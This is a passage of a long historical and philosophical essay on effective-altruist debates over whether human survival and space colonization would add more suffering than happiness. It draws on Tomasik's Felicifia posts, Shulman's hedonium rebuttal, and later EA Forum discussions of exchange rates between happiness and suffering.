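The alternative Tomasik had considered, promoting concern for animals, raised similar doubts. In August 2011 a member called Hedonic Treader objected that vegan booklets led only very indirectly to concern for wild animals, so their effect was probably small. He knew many vegetarians and vegans who would gladly spread jungles to other planets, including the predators and parasites. Mike Radivis replied that people who wouldn't change their diet for animals were even less likely to care about suffering AIs or the inhabitants of laboratory universes. Both may have been right, since concern for farm animals could be necessary for the wider concern but not sufficient. Hedonic Treader had more success when he raised wild-animal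 suffering directly and without judging anyone, and many people said they had never thought about nature that way.

A month later another member tried to calculate which causes were best. In *Cost-effectiveness of charities including existential risks*, Recumbent (2011) presented a spreadsheet covering climate change, global poverty and various ways humanity might die out. Recumbent gave a 1 percent chance to minds running on computers and a 10 percent chance to a civilization capturing all the energy of its star, and concluded that at least 10³⁰ future minds were at stake in expectation. Preventing extinction came out clearly ahead as long as the estimates were off by less than ten orders of magnitude. Taken literally, the results implied that humanity should spend more than its entire economy on these risks, though Recumbent expected the benefit of each extra dollar to fall long before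 that.

A member called rehoot replied that some of the probabilities were unknown or even unknowable, and suggested giving low, medium and high estimates for each. Recumbent liked the idea but thought the low estimates would not be very helpful, because many people considered some of these events impossible and would estimate zero. But whether zero is a reasonable estimate matters a great deal to someone deciding where to donate.

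Recumbent also tried to win over negative utilitarians, who might welcome some of these disasters. If some civilization was going to colonize the galaxy anyway, and humans would cause less suffering than a typical one, then even negative utilitarians should want humans to survive. Jesper Östman liked the argument but noted that making a human future free of suffering might still be more important than making humans more likely to survive.

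Tomasik was less sure that humans would be better than the alternatives. Human society is kinder than life in the wild, but humans would also be more likely to create animals and other minds like their own, and might torture one another on a large scale in wars. A paperclip maximizer might not need any minds that can feel, and many alien civilizations might not be conscious.

Recumbent's spreadsheet had counted a "positive singularity", in which superintelligent AI turns out well, as one of the best outcomes. After reading Tomasik's objections, Recumbent recognized that an AI could be good for humans and still run simulations full of suffering animals. Recumbent decided that "positive" would have to mean free of suffering, and that it made sense to split the singularity into several scenarios, though their probabilities would be harder to assign.

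## "A few dystopic future scenarios" (2011): is human survival good?

When Tomasik stopped giving to SIAI, he feared that preventing human extinction might do more harm than good. Robert Wiblin, an effective altruist later known for hosting the 80,000 Hours podcast, asked for examples of futures with a great deal of suffering. On 13 December 2011 Tomasik answered with a short list on Felicifia.

That list is now a small part of the thread. Tomasik added proposals for what to do on 5 December 2012, a new introduction the next day, and part of his reply to a rebuttal by Carl Shulman on 8 December. On 24 March 2013 he added an argument about probabilities. The new introduction is at the top, so readers see its boldest claim before the 2011 list. In 2011 Tomasik said he was only trying to "jump-start the imagination" and did not claim that his scenarios were the most likely. By December 2012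 he thought that if humans survived, they would most likely lose control of the future.

### Wildlife, simulations and subroutines

The first scenario was the spread of wildlife to other planets. The second was sentient simulations, which are computer simulations so detailed that the beings in them have feelings. The third, which Tomasik credited to Shulman, was "suffering subroutines", components that suffer while doing useful work within larger computer systems.

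Tomasik gave two reasons why anyone would run such simulations. Future people might re-create their own history, including its torture chambers, death camps and mental illnesses. Scientists might also simulate creatures that never existed, to find out what kinds of mind are possible. He imagined trillions upon trillions of reinforcement learners, which are programs that learn by trial and error from rewards and penalties. He based the idea on a simple program with a mouse and a cat, but his mice would be self-aware enough to feel terror at being eaten. Suffering inside computers had already appeared in fiction, including Iain Banks's 2010 novel *Surface Detail*, which has a war over virtual hells.

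In the finished essay, *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, Tomasik dropped the death camps and gave less lurid reasons. A superintelligence might simulate evolution on many kinds of planets to learn what aliens to expect, and most of the simulated animals would die in pain soon after birth. He raised the number of learners from trillions to decillions (a decillion is 10³³) and added that they would feel pleasure too.

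Tomasik also suggested that an AI planning a war might simulate battles, much as game-playing programs often choose a move by playing out many possible continuations and seeing which moves tend to end well. He thought the AI would need to simulate the battles in fine detail to predict them accurately. That is plausible for some decisions, but detail takes computing power that the AI could use for other things, so it would have reason to leave out the soldiers' feelings wherever a cruder model predicted their behavior equally well. The argument for detailed simulation is stronger for research on minds, where feelings may be the thing under study.

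Tomasik also thought that nearly every planet could become computing machinery for running simulations, whereas only some could support wildlife.

### Who would control the future?

In December 2012, Tomasik wrote that people who work to prevent extinction tend to assume that human values will shape the future if humanity survives. He thought competition would more likely favor agents that did not share those values. On this view, preventing an asteroid strike would mainly raise the chance that such agents took over the galaxy, with a smaller chance that human values prevailed.

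He took the idea from Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). Bostrom imagined "uploads", people whose brains have been copied into computers. Uploads could copy themselves almost instantly, so their population might double every few days or faster. No economy could grow that fast, so average income would fall to subsistence. Anyone who spent time or money on things that did not help them compete would be outcompeted by those who didn't.

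Bostrom described two ways this could end. In one, uploads outsource their arithmetic, talking and eventually decision-making to specialized modules, until no conscious minds remain to benefit from an enormously productive economy. In the other, the workers are still conscious but do only dull, repetitive work, because humor, love and play are no longer profitable. Bostrom argued that if such outcomes were the default, only a "singleton", a world order with one decision-making power at the top, could prevent them. It might tax outsourcing and subsidize minds that still enjoy themselves, but a country that tried this alone would fall behind its rivals.

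Tomasik's conclusion was much stronger than Bostrom's. Bostrom said explicitly that he was not predicting either outcome, and that he saw no strong reason for or against thinking evolution would go this way by default. His futures are also empty or joyless, not full of agony. The first might even suit someone who cares only about suffering, since nobody would be left to suffer. Tomasik therefore needed a further premise, that the winners of the competition would run painful simulations, use suffering subroutines and fight wars, and he gave reasons why these might be useful to them. But competition would eliminate pain as readily as play if pain were not useful, and nobody knew whether it would be.

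He later softened the claim. By March 2013 he thought there might be a more than 25 percent chance of a singleton if humans survived, and he noted that Bostrom considered one more likely than not. In the finished essay he wrote only that the probability of human values being realized "may not be very large". He added that a singleton might not help anyway, because it could be an AI with a pointless goal, or its values could change as it redesigned itself.

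Tomasik also thought human control might be no improvement, since humans might simulate nature for its beauty or to see their ancestors, as well as to learn science. "Simulating paperclips doesn't hurt anyone," he wrote, "but simulating cavemen (and cavemen prey) does."

Some people expected a sufficiently intelligent machine to discover the moral truth and act on it, which would make this worry unnecessary. Tomasik doubted that there is any moral truth, because the world can be explained more simply without one. Even if there were, he saw no reason why a superintelligence should care about it, since many brilliant people know how much farm animals suffer and eat meat anyway.

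The meat-eaters show that a person can know about suffering without being moved by it. They are weaker evidence that a mind could know the moral truth without being moved by it, because many of them don't believe that eating meat is wrong. But people who expect a machine to be good just because it is intelligent must assume both that moral truth exists and that knowing it is enough to make an agent act on it, so Tomasik had to cast doubt on only one of these claims.

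### The same numbers with the sign left open

Tomasik concluded that reducing extinction risk might actually be bad. This reverses Bostrom's argument about astronomical waste, using the same arithmetic. If *N* is again the number of future lives and *v* their average value, a project that raises the probability of survival by Δ*p* is worth

Δ*p* × *N* × *v*.

On Bostrom's estimate of 10³⁸ lives per century, raising the chance of human survival by one percentage point would add 10³⁶ expected lives for every century the civilization lasts. Tomasik accepted numbers of this size but doubted that the lives would be good on average.

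An example shows how sensitive the answer is. Suppose that 10³⁸ people live in some century and 1 percent of them are miserable. Let each happy life contain one unit of happiness and each miserable life one unit of suffering, in units that a typical classical utilitarian would accept. For someone whose exchange rate is *r*, the century is worth

10³⁸ × (0.99 − 0.01*r*).

A classical utilitarian, with *r* = 1, gets a total of +9.8 × 10³⁷ and should consider the century very good. At *r* = 99 the total is exactly zero. At *r* = 1,000 it is about −9 × 10³⁸, which makes the same century a catastrophe.

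More generally, if a share *s* of all lives is miserable, the total turns negative once *s* is greater than 1/(1 + *r*):

| Exchange rate | Share of miserable lives above which the total is negative |
|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 10 to 1 | 9.1% |
| 100 to 1 | 0.99% |
| 1,000 to 1 | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 to 1 | 0.0001% |

These thresholds depend on the intensity of the suffering but not on the size of the population. If each miserable life contained 100 units of suffering, a classical utilitarian would have to use the 100-to-1 threshold, and a future in which just over 1 percent of lives were miserable would be bad.

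Tomasik did not conclude that people should try to bring about extinction. He preferred spreading values, and thought the two most valuable changes were concern for wild animals and for artificial minds that neither look nor act like humans. He described spreading values as another way to reduce existential risk, which in Bostrom's sense is broader than extinction and would presumably include a galaxy full of suffering.

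### Seventy-five percent of what?

On 24 March 2013 Tomasik put the probability that space colonization would "cause more suffering than it reduces" at about 75 percent. He was estimating whether there would be more suffering with colonization than without it, not whether there would be more suffering than happiness, although the phrase "net suffering" in the passage's heading can suggest the second reading. In the finished essay, where the figure is about 70 percent, he states that he is ignoring happiness and grants in a footnote that colonization would plausibly increase happiness as well.

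The century in the example above has 10³⁶ miserable people, far more suffering than an empty galaxy would contain, yet a classical utilitarian would still consider the century wonderful. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives a more extreme case, in which some event adds 10²⁵ unhappy beings to a future that already has 10³⁵ happy ones. This counts as an s-risk, although there are ten billion happy beings for every unhappy one. If each being's happiness or suffering is the same size, the total would stay positive even if suffering counted a million times as much as happiness.

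Seen this way, 75 percent is cautious, because almost any civilization that filled the galaxy would contain more suffering than Earth does now. The other 25 percent has to come mainly from futures in which colonists prevent more suffering elsewhere than they add, for instance by restraining cruel aliens.

The ambiguity caused trouble later, when Tomasik and others answered a set of forecasting questions, including whether colonization would "cause net suffering". Tomasik had meant suffering alone. A classical utilitarian took the question to be about happiness minus suffering and answered 1 percent, but gave 99 percent for an increase in suffering itself. (He has since withdrawn both numbers.) Tomasik then reworded the question. Although he was the best-known pessimist of the circle, he put the chance that colonization would cause more suffering than happiness, as a typical classical utilitarian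 would judge it, at slightly below 50 percent.

He added that the average might be better than these odds suggest, because a few extreme futures could dominate it and very good ones were plausibly more likely than very bad ones. The EA Forum post *Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction* defends survival on the similar ground that agents who deliberately create good things are more likely than agents who deliberately create bad things. Shulman's December 2012 rebuttal had already made Tomasik more willing to believe that the future is good by classical standards.

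### Survive now, decide later

According to the argument from option value, even someone who has no idea whether the future will be good might want humanity to survive for now. Extinction is permanent, but a surviving humanity can learn more and stop expanding if expansion turns out to be a mistake.

In March 2013, Tomasik replied that this argument assumes future people will do the right thing. If they discovered a vast new source of computing power, he thought, most would use it to run many more minds, some of which might suffer terribly. People generally prefer to create life and consciousness rather than prevent them, so having the option to stop would not mean that anyone used it. He also thought waiting was dangerous, because within a few decades it might be too late to influence what happened.

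Suppose that a good future is worth +1, a bad one −1 and no future 0, and that good and bad are equally likely. If our descendants could never stop a bad future, survival would have an expected value of zero. If they would always stop one, the value rises to 0.5. If they would stop only one bad future in ten, it is 0.5 − 0.45 = 0.05, so the option value is only a tenth as large.

We have good reason to expect something closer to the second case, because the worst futures are likely to be the ones where nobody with power wants to stop. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, a post from 2023, collects several statements of this point. One comes from Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz, who believe reducing extinction risk is good overall but consider this argument for it weak. They expect most future suffering to come from indifferent or malicious agents, who would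 make worse decisions about space than people could make today. In another, Anthony DiGiovanni points out that once civilizations settle distant stars, they may be too far apart to coordinate.

Careful reflection would not necessarily help either, if the people reflecting have the wrong values. One commenter on the post imagined paperclip maximizers who put off filling the universe with paperclips until they have thought hard about whether to make them green or blue. Tomasik's position has the same problem, because descendants with ordinary values might stop a future that had more suffering than happiness, but they would hardly stop one that was bad only if suffering counts a million times as much as happiness.

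Lukas Gloor, whom the post also quotes, thinks the remaining option value makes preventing extinction noticeably more important, though not overwhelmingly so. Our descendants will know more than we do, and they might discover something that changes the question, such as a way to deal with infinite quantities. In the finished essay, Tomasik dropped his warning about delay and granted that waiting to learn more might be worthwhile overall, perhaps with concessions to suffering reducers (his term for people whose main moral aim is to reduce suffering) to compensate for the added risk.

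### What preventing a nuclear war would do

In another Felicifia thread, written by mid-March 2013, Tomasik said that if he had a button to stop our descendants from colonizing the galaxy and had to decide at once, he would press it. He gave about a 70 percent chance that colonization would be bad on balance. But real projects have effects beyond changing the chance of colonization. Efforts to prevent nuclear war, for example, also prevent wars that humanity would survive, and a civilization that rebuilt after such a war might be more brutal when it reached space.

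Tomasik tried to compare the two effects. If a good colonization counts as +1 and a bad one as −1, colonization has an expected value of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. He supposed that nuclear war had a 0.4 percent chance of halting technology forever and a 16 percent chance of causing destruction from which civilization would recover. Preventing the permanent halt therefore had an expected value of −0.4 × 0.004 = −0.0016. He assumed that preventing the recoverable wars would make the future 5 percent less barbaric and that colonization had a 20 percent chance of happening at all, which gave an expected value of 0.16 × 0.05 × 0.2 = +0.0016. Tomasik admitted that he had rigged the numbers so that the two values would cancel.

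Tomasik mistakenly multiplied the benefit, but not the harm, by the 20 percent chance of colonization. If colonization follows only one time in five, preventing a permanent halt raises the probability of colonization by 0.0008, not 0.004, and the harm is only 0.00032. On his own figures, then, preventing nuclear war is good even for someone who would press the button.

The inputs are guesses, so this settles little, but it shows that a person can hope humanity never colonizes space and still support much of the work that makes its survival more likely. On 19 March, however, Tomasik wrote at the top of the thread that he now found the argument less convincing and was more worried that people working against extinction were causing astronomical suffering. He posted the 75 percent estimate five days later.

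### Later attempts to answer the question

Jacy Reese Anthis, the former Felicifia member, made one of the more systematic attempts to answer this question in 2022. He listed the main arguments on each side, scored each one, and combined his own scores and other people's in several ways. About 30 percent of the totals were highly negative, 40 percent weakly negative and 30 percent weakly positive. Almost none were highly positive. These percentages show how much the answer depends on the scores and how they are combined, and are not the probabilities of each kind of future. Anthis advised readers to treat all such estimates with great suspicion. He concluded, much as Tomasik had, that humanity should make sure a future in space would be worth living in before creating it.

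DiGiovanni wrote a long reply to Brauner and Grosse-Holz, who had argued that our descendants would probably share our considered values and have the technology to act on them. He thought this underestimated how badly people treat beings unlike themselves. Anyone who predicted in 1921 that moral progress would prevent a large increase in the suffering humans cause would have been completely wrong, because of factory farming. He expected something similar with artificial minds, which are stranger to us than chickens. His other main objection was to the moral view that happiness and suffering simply add up, which implies that enough lives barely worth living can compensate for any number of lives of pure torment. He concluded that the value of reducing extinction risk is uncertain, but he strongly opposed trying to increase that risk.

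The question reached a wider audience in March 2025 with the EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week*. Participants voted on whether extra effort would do more good by reducing the chance of "our extinction" or by improving the futures in which "we" survive. "We" meant all intelligent life originating on Earth, including machines, so an AI that killed every human and built a flourishing civilization would count as survival. Will MacAskill pointed out that most AI safety work therefore counted as improving the future, which many voters were unlikely to realize.

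Some comments in the *Discussion Thread* could have come from Felicifia. One voter thought the far future would be bad on average, so reducing extinction risk "just multiplies" the harm. Another asked why people shouldn't then try to increase the risk. A third replied that this would be hard to do without breaking good rules such as not lying and not killing people. Others thought that improving the future mattered more but saw fewer practical ways to do it. At least one forum member objected to debating this in public at all, arguing that it would alienate potential allies and settle nothing useful.

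In 2025, the economists Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden granted that future lives are good but questioned whether extinction is the only disaster that permanently reduces their number. If a nuclear war killed half of humanity and destroyed half of all buildings and machines, each survivor would have as much to work with as before, so wages would stay the same. In standard economic models, people would then go on having the same number of children, and the population would remain half as large as it would otherwise have been, forever. Per person killed, such a war would prevent as many future lives as extinction would.

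In these models, saving people and adding enough capital for them to work with makes the population permanently larger. Assuming 10²⁴ expected future lives, Alexandrie and Eden calculate that $100 spent this way adds about 2.75 × 10¹¹ lives, though they warn against taking the number literally. Anyone who thinks future lives would be bad on average has the same reason to worry about this kind of aid as about preventing extinction.

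## Carl Shulman's reply: could future happiness outweigh future suffering?

On 8 December 2012, two days after Tomasik wrote the new introduction to his Felicifia post, Carl Shulman posted a rebuttal in the same thread. Tomasik called it thorough, linked to it from his own post and answered the same day. He said it had made him think the future was more likely to be good by the standards of people who minded burning at the stake less than he did, but it didn't change how he himself weighed happiness against suffering. He thought most of Shulman's points made no difference to negative or negative-leaning utilitarians, whose only option was to try to shape the future.

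Shulman had been arguing for a more hopeful view on his blog since March. In one post he questioned whether pain must be more intense than pleasure, and in another whether competition would eliminate everyone who spends resources on happiness. He also thought a civilization free of fierce competition might avoid suffering subroutines simply because people were humane.

### Pleasure per joule

Shulman (2012), in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, added to Bostrom's picture of a civilization that uses the energy of the stars that it could run programs with just the features needed to feel as good or as bad as possible. He called computing hardware that produces the most pleasure per unit of energy "hedonium", and hardware that produces the most pain per unit of energy "dolorium". Bostrom used the word "hedonium" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* (EA Forum, *Hedonium*).

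If a civilization spent even a modest share of a galaxy's energy on either, all the humans and animals on its planets would hardly affect the total. A hedonistic utilitarian, who counts only pleasure and pain, could then estimate the value of colonization as

*h* × *H* − *d* × *D*,

where *h* and *d* are the amounts of energy that one expects to go into hedonium and dolorium, and *H* and *D* are the pleasure and pain that each yields per joule. Shulman's default assumption was that *H* = *D*. Pleasure and pain both have to be open to conscious reflection and connected to memory and decision-making, so he saw no reason why one should cost more energy than the other.

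Most people would say that the worst pains are worse than the best pleasures are good. Shulman thought evolution could explain this. An animal that dies of an injury loses all its future chances to reproduce, while one that misses a chance to mate loses only that chance. So it makes sense that a deadly injury hurts more than an orgasm pleases. But an engineer building hedonium, who would not be trying to keep an animal alive, could turn pleasure up to the maximum. For the same reason, he thought the argument that wild animals have more to avoid than to seek was irrelevant to hedonium.

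Two days before his rebuttal, Shulman published a post suggesting that even ordinary breeding could change how much animals suffer. He cited a study in which turkeys with the genes of 1966 and turkeys with the genes of 2003 ate the same old-fashioned diet. The 1966 type reached 21 pounds and the 2003 type reached 39. Breeders could similarly select for less fear or lower levels of the stress hormone cortisol, though he added that this would not justify factory farming. Feelings are harder to measure than weight, however, and a breeder might end up with animals that show less distress without feeling less of it.

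If *H* = *D*, a classical utilitarian would consider colonization good as long as more energy goes into hedonium than into dolorium. Shulman thought fairly weak benevolence would be enough, since few people would want to fill star systems with pain. Even selfishness might help, because some agents might turn themselves, or copies of themselves, into hedonium.

A small amount of hedonium could outweigh the suffering caused by a much larger amount of computing. Suppose a civilization spends 0.1 percent of its energy on hedonium and the rest on useful computing, which produces no pleasure and incidentally causes one ten-thousandth as much suffering per joule as dolorium would. If turning all its energy into dolorium would produce one unit of suffering, this civilization produces about 0.0001 units of suffering and 0.001 units of pleasure, so pleasure outweighs suffering by ten to one. Without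 the hedonium, only the suffering would remain. Shulman's optimism therefore depends on someone wanting to make hedonium and being free to do so.

Shulman's reply also depends on hedonium being what people should want. In a later online discussion, one skeptic objected that a good human life contains much more than pleasure, whereas pain alone is enough to ruin one. Large amounts of what humans value might therefore be harder to produce than large amounts of what they dread. Another participant replied that future minds, even very humanlike ones, might differ from us in ways that made great happiness much easier to produce. That is possible, but someone who thinks hedonium has no value has no reason to count it against anyone's suffering.

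### The Eudaimonians and the Locusts

Bostrom worried in 2004 that minds which spend time or money on enjoyment would lose out to minds that don't. Shulman took up this problem in September 2012 by imagining two neighboring civilizations that start colonizing an empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people leading rich, happy lives. The Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible, and they produce little welfare or even cause misery.

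Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians would spread almost as fast as the Locusts. They could behave like Locusts until they reached the most distant galaxies within range, and only then start using resources to create happiness. Because stars last a long time, the Eudaimonians would lose little by waiting. He thought that even if each side ended up with half the universe, the result could be half as good as if the Eudaimonians had taken all of it.

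This is a good answer to the claim that kindness must slow a civilization down. But the figure of one half is right only if the Locusts' territory is worth about nothing. If their half contains as much misery as the other half contains happiness, a classical utilitarian would value the whole at zero, and a negative-leaning one would consider it a catastrophe. The Eudaimonians may also cause suffering while still living like Locusts.

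A later critic pointed out that Shulman's argument assumes colonists keep the territory they settle. If Locusts can attack old colonies, the Eudaimonians can never safely stop competing. They would also have to remember, perhaps billions of years later, why they were expanding. One defender answered that selection favors patience and a desire for resources, and should leave people's preferences about distant generations mostly unchanged. The critic thought it very unlikely that selection would happen to preserve any particular set of values.

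### From 2-to-50 to a thousand years of happiness

In his reply of December 2012, Tomasik allowed that the future might contain more expected pleasure than suffering. Given how little anyone knew, he thought the two amounts were probably within a few orders of magnitude of each other. Later, when someone reported him as believing that expected happiness exceeds expected suffering by a factor of 2 to 50, he confirmed that these bounds seemed reasonable at normal people's exchange rates.

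If the future will contain either a huge amount of happiness or an equally huge amount of suffering, a ratio of 2 corresponds to a one-in-three chance of the bad future, and a ratio of 50 to a chance of about 2 percent. So even the hopeful end of Tomasik's range leaves room for serious worry. The Center on Long-Term Risk's rule compares this ratio with a person's exchange rate. By that rule, a classical utilitarian should want humanity to survive at any ratio in the range, but someone with an exchange rate of 20 would need a better estimate before deciding.

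Tomasik added, with a smiley, that he considered normal exchange rates between suffering and happiness "insane". He described them as accepting a minute of medieval torture in return for a few days or weeks of good life. He himself would want thousands of years of good life for a minute of burning at the stake.

Take a week as the normal price and 1,000 years as his. A thousand years contain about 52,000 weeks, so Tomasik gives this kind of pain about 52,000 times as much weight as he thinks a normal person does. If he weighed all suffering this way, a future with 2 to 50 units of happiness for each unit of suffering would be worth between 2 − 52,000 and 50 − 52,000, or roughly −52,000 in either case. The happiness would make up for less than a thousandth of the suffering. For the future to break even, the ratio would have to be about 1,000 times higher than his most hopeful figure. (His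 later rate of a million to one would mean asking for about 19,000 years of happiness per minute.)

It would be unfair to apply that weight to every headache. Suppose instead that it applies only to suffering as bad as burning, and that Tomasik weighs milder pains as other people do. If such agony makes up a share *q* of all future suffering, measured in normal units, the total turns negative once

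52,000*q* + (1 − *q*) > *R*,

where *R* is the ratio of happiness to suffering. With *R* = 50, this happens when *q* is just under 0.1 percent. With *R* = 2, it happens at about 0.002 percent. A future would have to be almost entirely free of extreme suffering for him to welcome it.

By March 2013 Tomasik was unsure whether any amount of happiness could outweigh the worst suffering, but he wrote in *Am I NLU or NU?* (Tomasik, 2013) that the question had little practical importance. Judging by the calculation above, this may be because moving from 52,000 to infinity would hardly change his verdict on any future he thought likely.

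If people are unsure of their exchange rate between happiness and suffering, the average they get depends on which of the two they use as the unit. Suppose someone gives a 50 percent chance to a rate of one unit of happiness to one of suffering, and a 50 percent chance to a million to one. Measured in happiness, it takes about 500,000 units on average to outweigh a unit of suffering. Measured in suffering, a unit of happiness is worth about half a unit on average, so the rate is only two to one. A future with 50 units of happiness for each unit of suffering therefore looks disastrous by the first average and excellent by the second. Tomasik himself has warned against this kind of averaging.

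### Are such exchange rates outliers?

Gregory Lewis, a doctor and effective altruist, criticized such rates in a comment on the EA Forum. He was replying to a member who doubted that people working to prevent extinction would endure one minute of torture to save civilization. Lewis discussed an illustration by the Foundational Research Institute, in which a person is offered 40 years of happiness in return for a week of torture. He said he would accept, and guessed that he would be indifferent if the happiness lasted somewhere between ten weeks and two years.

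If a week of torture is simply many minutes added together, the various rates can go on one scale:

| Whose rate | Happy time that makes up for one minute of torture |
|---|---|
| Lewis | 10 to 100 minutes |
| The institute's illustration | About a day and a half |
| Normal people, according to Tomasik | A few days to a few weeks |
| Tomasik | Thousands of years |

Lewis calculated that refusing a minute of torture for 40 years of happiness implies a rate of about 100 million to one. Forty years contain about 21 million minutes, so he overstated the rate roughly fivefold. This error hardly affects his point. The gap between Lewis and Tomasik's "normal people", which is at least 40-fold, matters more. Nobody seems to have established what the ordinary rate is.

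Lewis's evidence was mostly about how people judge their own lives, and most say they are glad to be alive. He recalled having the worst muscle cramp of his life during a happy afternoon in a swimming pool, and thought the fun easily outweighed it. He also quoted the memoir of Michelle Knight, who describes her life as a blessing even though a kidnapper held and abused her for eleven years. Lewis inferred that for her about three units of happiness had outweighed one of suffering. Since people with extreme exchange rates are a small minority even among philosophers, he thought they should be modest and give weight to the majority's view.

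Knight's testimony doesn't support so exact a figure. She wrote that the blessing was to have come out alive and to be able to help other people. That is a judgment about her life now, and may not be about whether its pleasures outweighed the abuse. People who have survived something terrible may also remember the pain less vividly than they felt it, and those who killed themselves can't be asked. Tomasik thinks any such evidence would need correcting for faulty memory and for the will to live.

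Lewis expected this kind of debunking and replied that it applies to both sides. Depression makes people pessimistic and less able to feel pleasure, so someone with an extreme exchange rate may underestimate how good happiness is. Others have made the same point about evolution. If natural selection gave us a will to live whether or not our lives are good, it also gave us our horror of intense pain, and neither instinct is obviously a better guide to what matters.

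The member Lewis was answering had raised a different objection: Lewis would be accepting torture for himself, while the victims in a colonized galaxy would not have agreed to anything. This member did not claim to be a negative utilitarian. Someone can have an ordinary exchange rate between pleasure and suffering in their own life and still deny that one person's pleasure can justify another's torture. Lewis's surveys and memoirs don't address that view.

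In the discussion of Tomasik's 2-to-50 estimate, one participant suspected that people come closer to his exchange rate when they think about others than when they think about themselves. Another pointed out that people don't put down a pet with a painful but treatable injury, campaign against childbirth because it hurts, or consider a single case of torture worse than many deaths. The first two examples show that most people let happiness outweigh some pain, which Tomasik also did when he called himself negative-leaning. Only the torture example counts against a rate like his, and it leaves the number of deaths unspecified.

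### What is a unit of pleasure?

Shulman's claim that *H* = *D* assumes that pleasure and pain come in comparable amounts. Knutsson (2017) doubted that anyone had explained what these amounts are. He asked, for example, whether fear or pride is more energy-efficient. One could call a unit of fear a "fearon" and a unit of pride a "pridon", but it makes no sense to ask which takes more joules to produce until somebody says how much pride is in a pridon.

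Philosophers have proposed using the smallest difference a person can notice as the unit for measuring pleasure and pain. Knutsson thought this might work for moderate pleasures and pains in humans, though it is less clear for fish. It could be badly misleading for optimized hardware. An engineer might build a machine that registers an enormous number of tiny differences without feeling anything especially intense, and many people would think the unit overstated how much pleasure or pain the machine felt.

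Shulman had anticipated part of this. He granted that measurement involves moral assumptions, but thought the symmetry held if one looked at agents' choices or the number of neurons involved. Knutsson replied that counting neurons helps only if one already knows which pleasure is the same size as which pain. He also asked how existing choices could support *H* = *D*. The question is fair because Shulman had argued that evolution makes today's pains and pleasures a misleading guide to what engineers could build.

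Even if *H* = *D*, the worst pain might still be far more intense than the best pleasure. Hedonium is hardware that produces the greatest sum of pleasure, which could consist of a vast number of mild pleasures. Someone like Tomasik, who cares most about extreme suffering, can therefore accept Shulman's equation without becoming more hopeful. *H* and *D* also describe only what the hardware does once it is running, and machines that produce pain might take less effort or fewer resources to design.

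The philosopher Ole Martin Moen gives a partial answer to Knutsson in *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains*. He argues that pleasure and pain are opposite sides of a single dimension of experience, which would make them comparable. But the two sides of a single scale need not be symmetrical. Temperature, for example, has a lowest point but no comparable highest one, and cooling a room by one degree need not take as much energy as heating it by one degree.

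Some people who focus on suffering think no experience is better than the absence of suffering. Magnus Vinding discusses this possibility in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* (2022), which answers arguments like Shulman's. If we act mainly to satisfy bothersome needs, then perfect contentment may be the best possible state, as some followers of Epicurus believed. In that case hedonium could be no better than the absence of pain. Lewis's blunt reply to such views was that he often enjoys things he had not been craving.

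### When can good lives outweigh bad ones?

Recent philosophers have approached the question through familiar kinds of life instead of digital minds. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, mostly discussed humans and animals. He worried that digital minds might be so alien that anyone reasoning about them would get lost in "conceptual fog".

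One of his targets was David Benatar, who argues that coming into existence is always a harm, because suffering is bad while missing out on pleasure is not bad for someone who never exists. Benatar accepts that a life with only mild pleasure would be no worse than never being born. Mogensen imagined such a life, worth 1 in each of two periods, and compared it with a life worth 5 in the first and −1 in the second. The second life seems better, so it can't be worse than never being born. To resist this, Benatar would apparently have to deny that it can ever be better to suffer at one time for greater happiness at another. The example is persuasive because −1 is a small pain. If the second period contained a minute of burning, Tomasik and Lewis would still disagree about it.

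Mogensen also questioned the assumption that enough bad lives can always outweigh any number of good ones. Suppose we describe each life with two numbers, one for higher goods such as artistic creativity and one for simple pleasures and pains. We add up each separately, and compare the totals for simple pleasures and pains only if the totals for higher goods are tied. One person at (1, 0) and a trillion animals at (0, −1) then total (1, −10¹²), which counts as better than an empty world. On such a view, someone might think that no number of slightly bad lives, perhaps including those of factory-farmed chickens, could outweigh the best human lives.

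This reverses the threshold view, on which no amount of happiness makes up for the worst suffering. The reversed view would help an optimist if most future suffering were mild. It would help much less in the scenarios that Tomasik feared, because torture might well lower the first number too, and enough torture would then outweigh the good lives.

Critical-level utilitarianism also makes the future look worse, without giving pain extra weight. It holds that adding a life improves the world only if the life's welfare is above some level *c*. If *c* is 10, a happy life at +50 contributes 40 and a miserable one at −50 contributes −60, so the pair makes the world worse by 20. Adding a life between 0 and 10 also makes the world worse, even though that life is worth living. Mogensen applied the theory to most wild animals. It could also count against hedonium, if hedonium consisted of many brief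 minds that each felt only a little pleasure in total.

### Which parts can evidence settle?

With an exchange rate of *r*, colonization on Shulman's model is good only if

*h*/*d* > *r* × *D*/*H*.

The left side is a matter of fact that depends on who controls the future, what they want, and whether competition leaves them free to act on it. People could learn something about this by watching whether anyone chooses to create happy minds or cruel ones as computing becomes cheap. Lewis thought hedonium could push the ratio of pleasure to pain to about 10¹⁰ to one, which would exceed even Tomasik's rate of a million. His opponent replied that competitors would have little reason to make hedonium because it does no useful work.

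Whether *D* equals *H* is a question for engineers and neuroscientists, but only after someone defines the units. Research could also show whether minds can work without pain. Tomasik wrote in *Why organisms feel both suffering and happiness*, on his website, that he remained "very confused" about why animals need both pain and pleasure. Even if pleasure alone could motivate a mind, he doubted that our robot descendants would care enough to build minds that way.

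The exchange rate *r* is different. Tomasik imagined an ideal process in which people hear every moral argument and even experience extreme suffering briefly, under controlled conditions, to judge how bad it is. Minds much smarter than ours would correct for their biases. Such a process might narrow the disagreement considerably, but Tomasik granted that a view his own idealized self found compelling might not convince someone else's idealized self. In the earlier online discussion, one participant said that by "insane" he just meant a rate very different from his own, and admitted he had no reason to favor his rate over other people's.

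## "Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering" (2011–2013): rival civilizations and the case for compromise

Shulman and Tomasik had mostly compared a colonized galaxy with an empty one. But if humans stay on Earth, another civilization may colonize the galaxy later. Recumbent had raised this possibility on Felicifia in 2011, as a reason for even negative utilitarians to want humanity to survive. Tomasik quantified it in the finished version of his essay. In that version, he also stopped asking people to be less enthusiastic about space and instead proposed a bargain with them.

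### If humans stay at home

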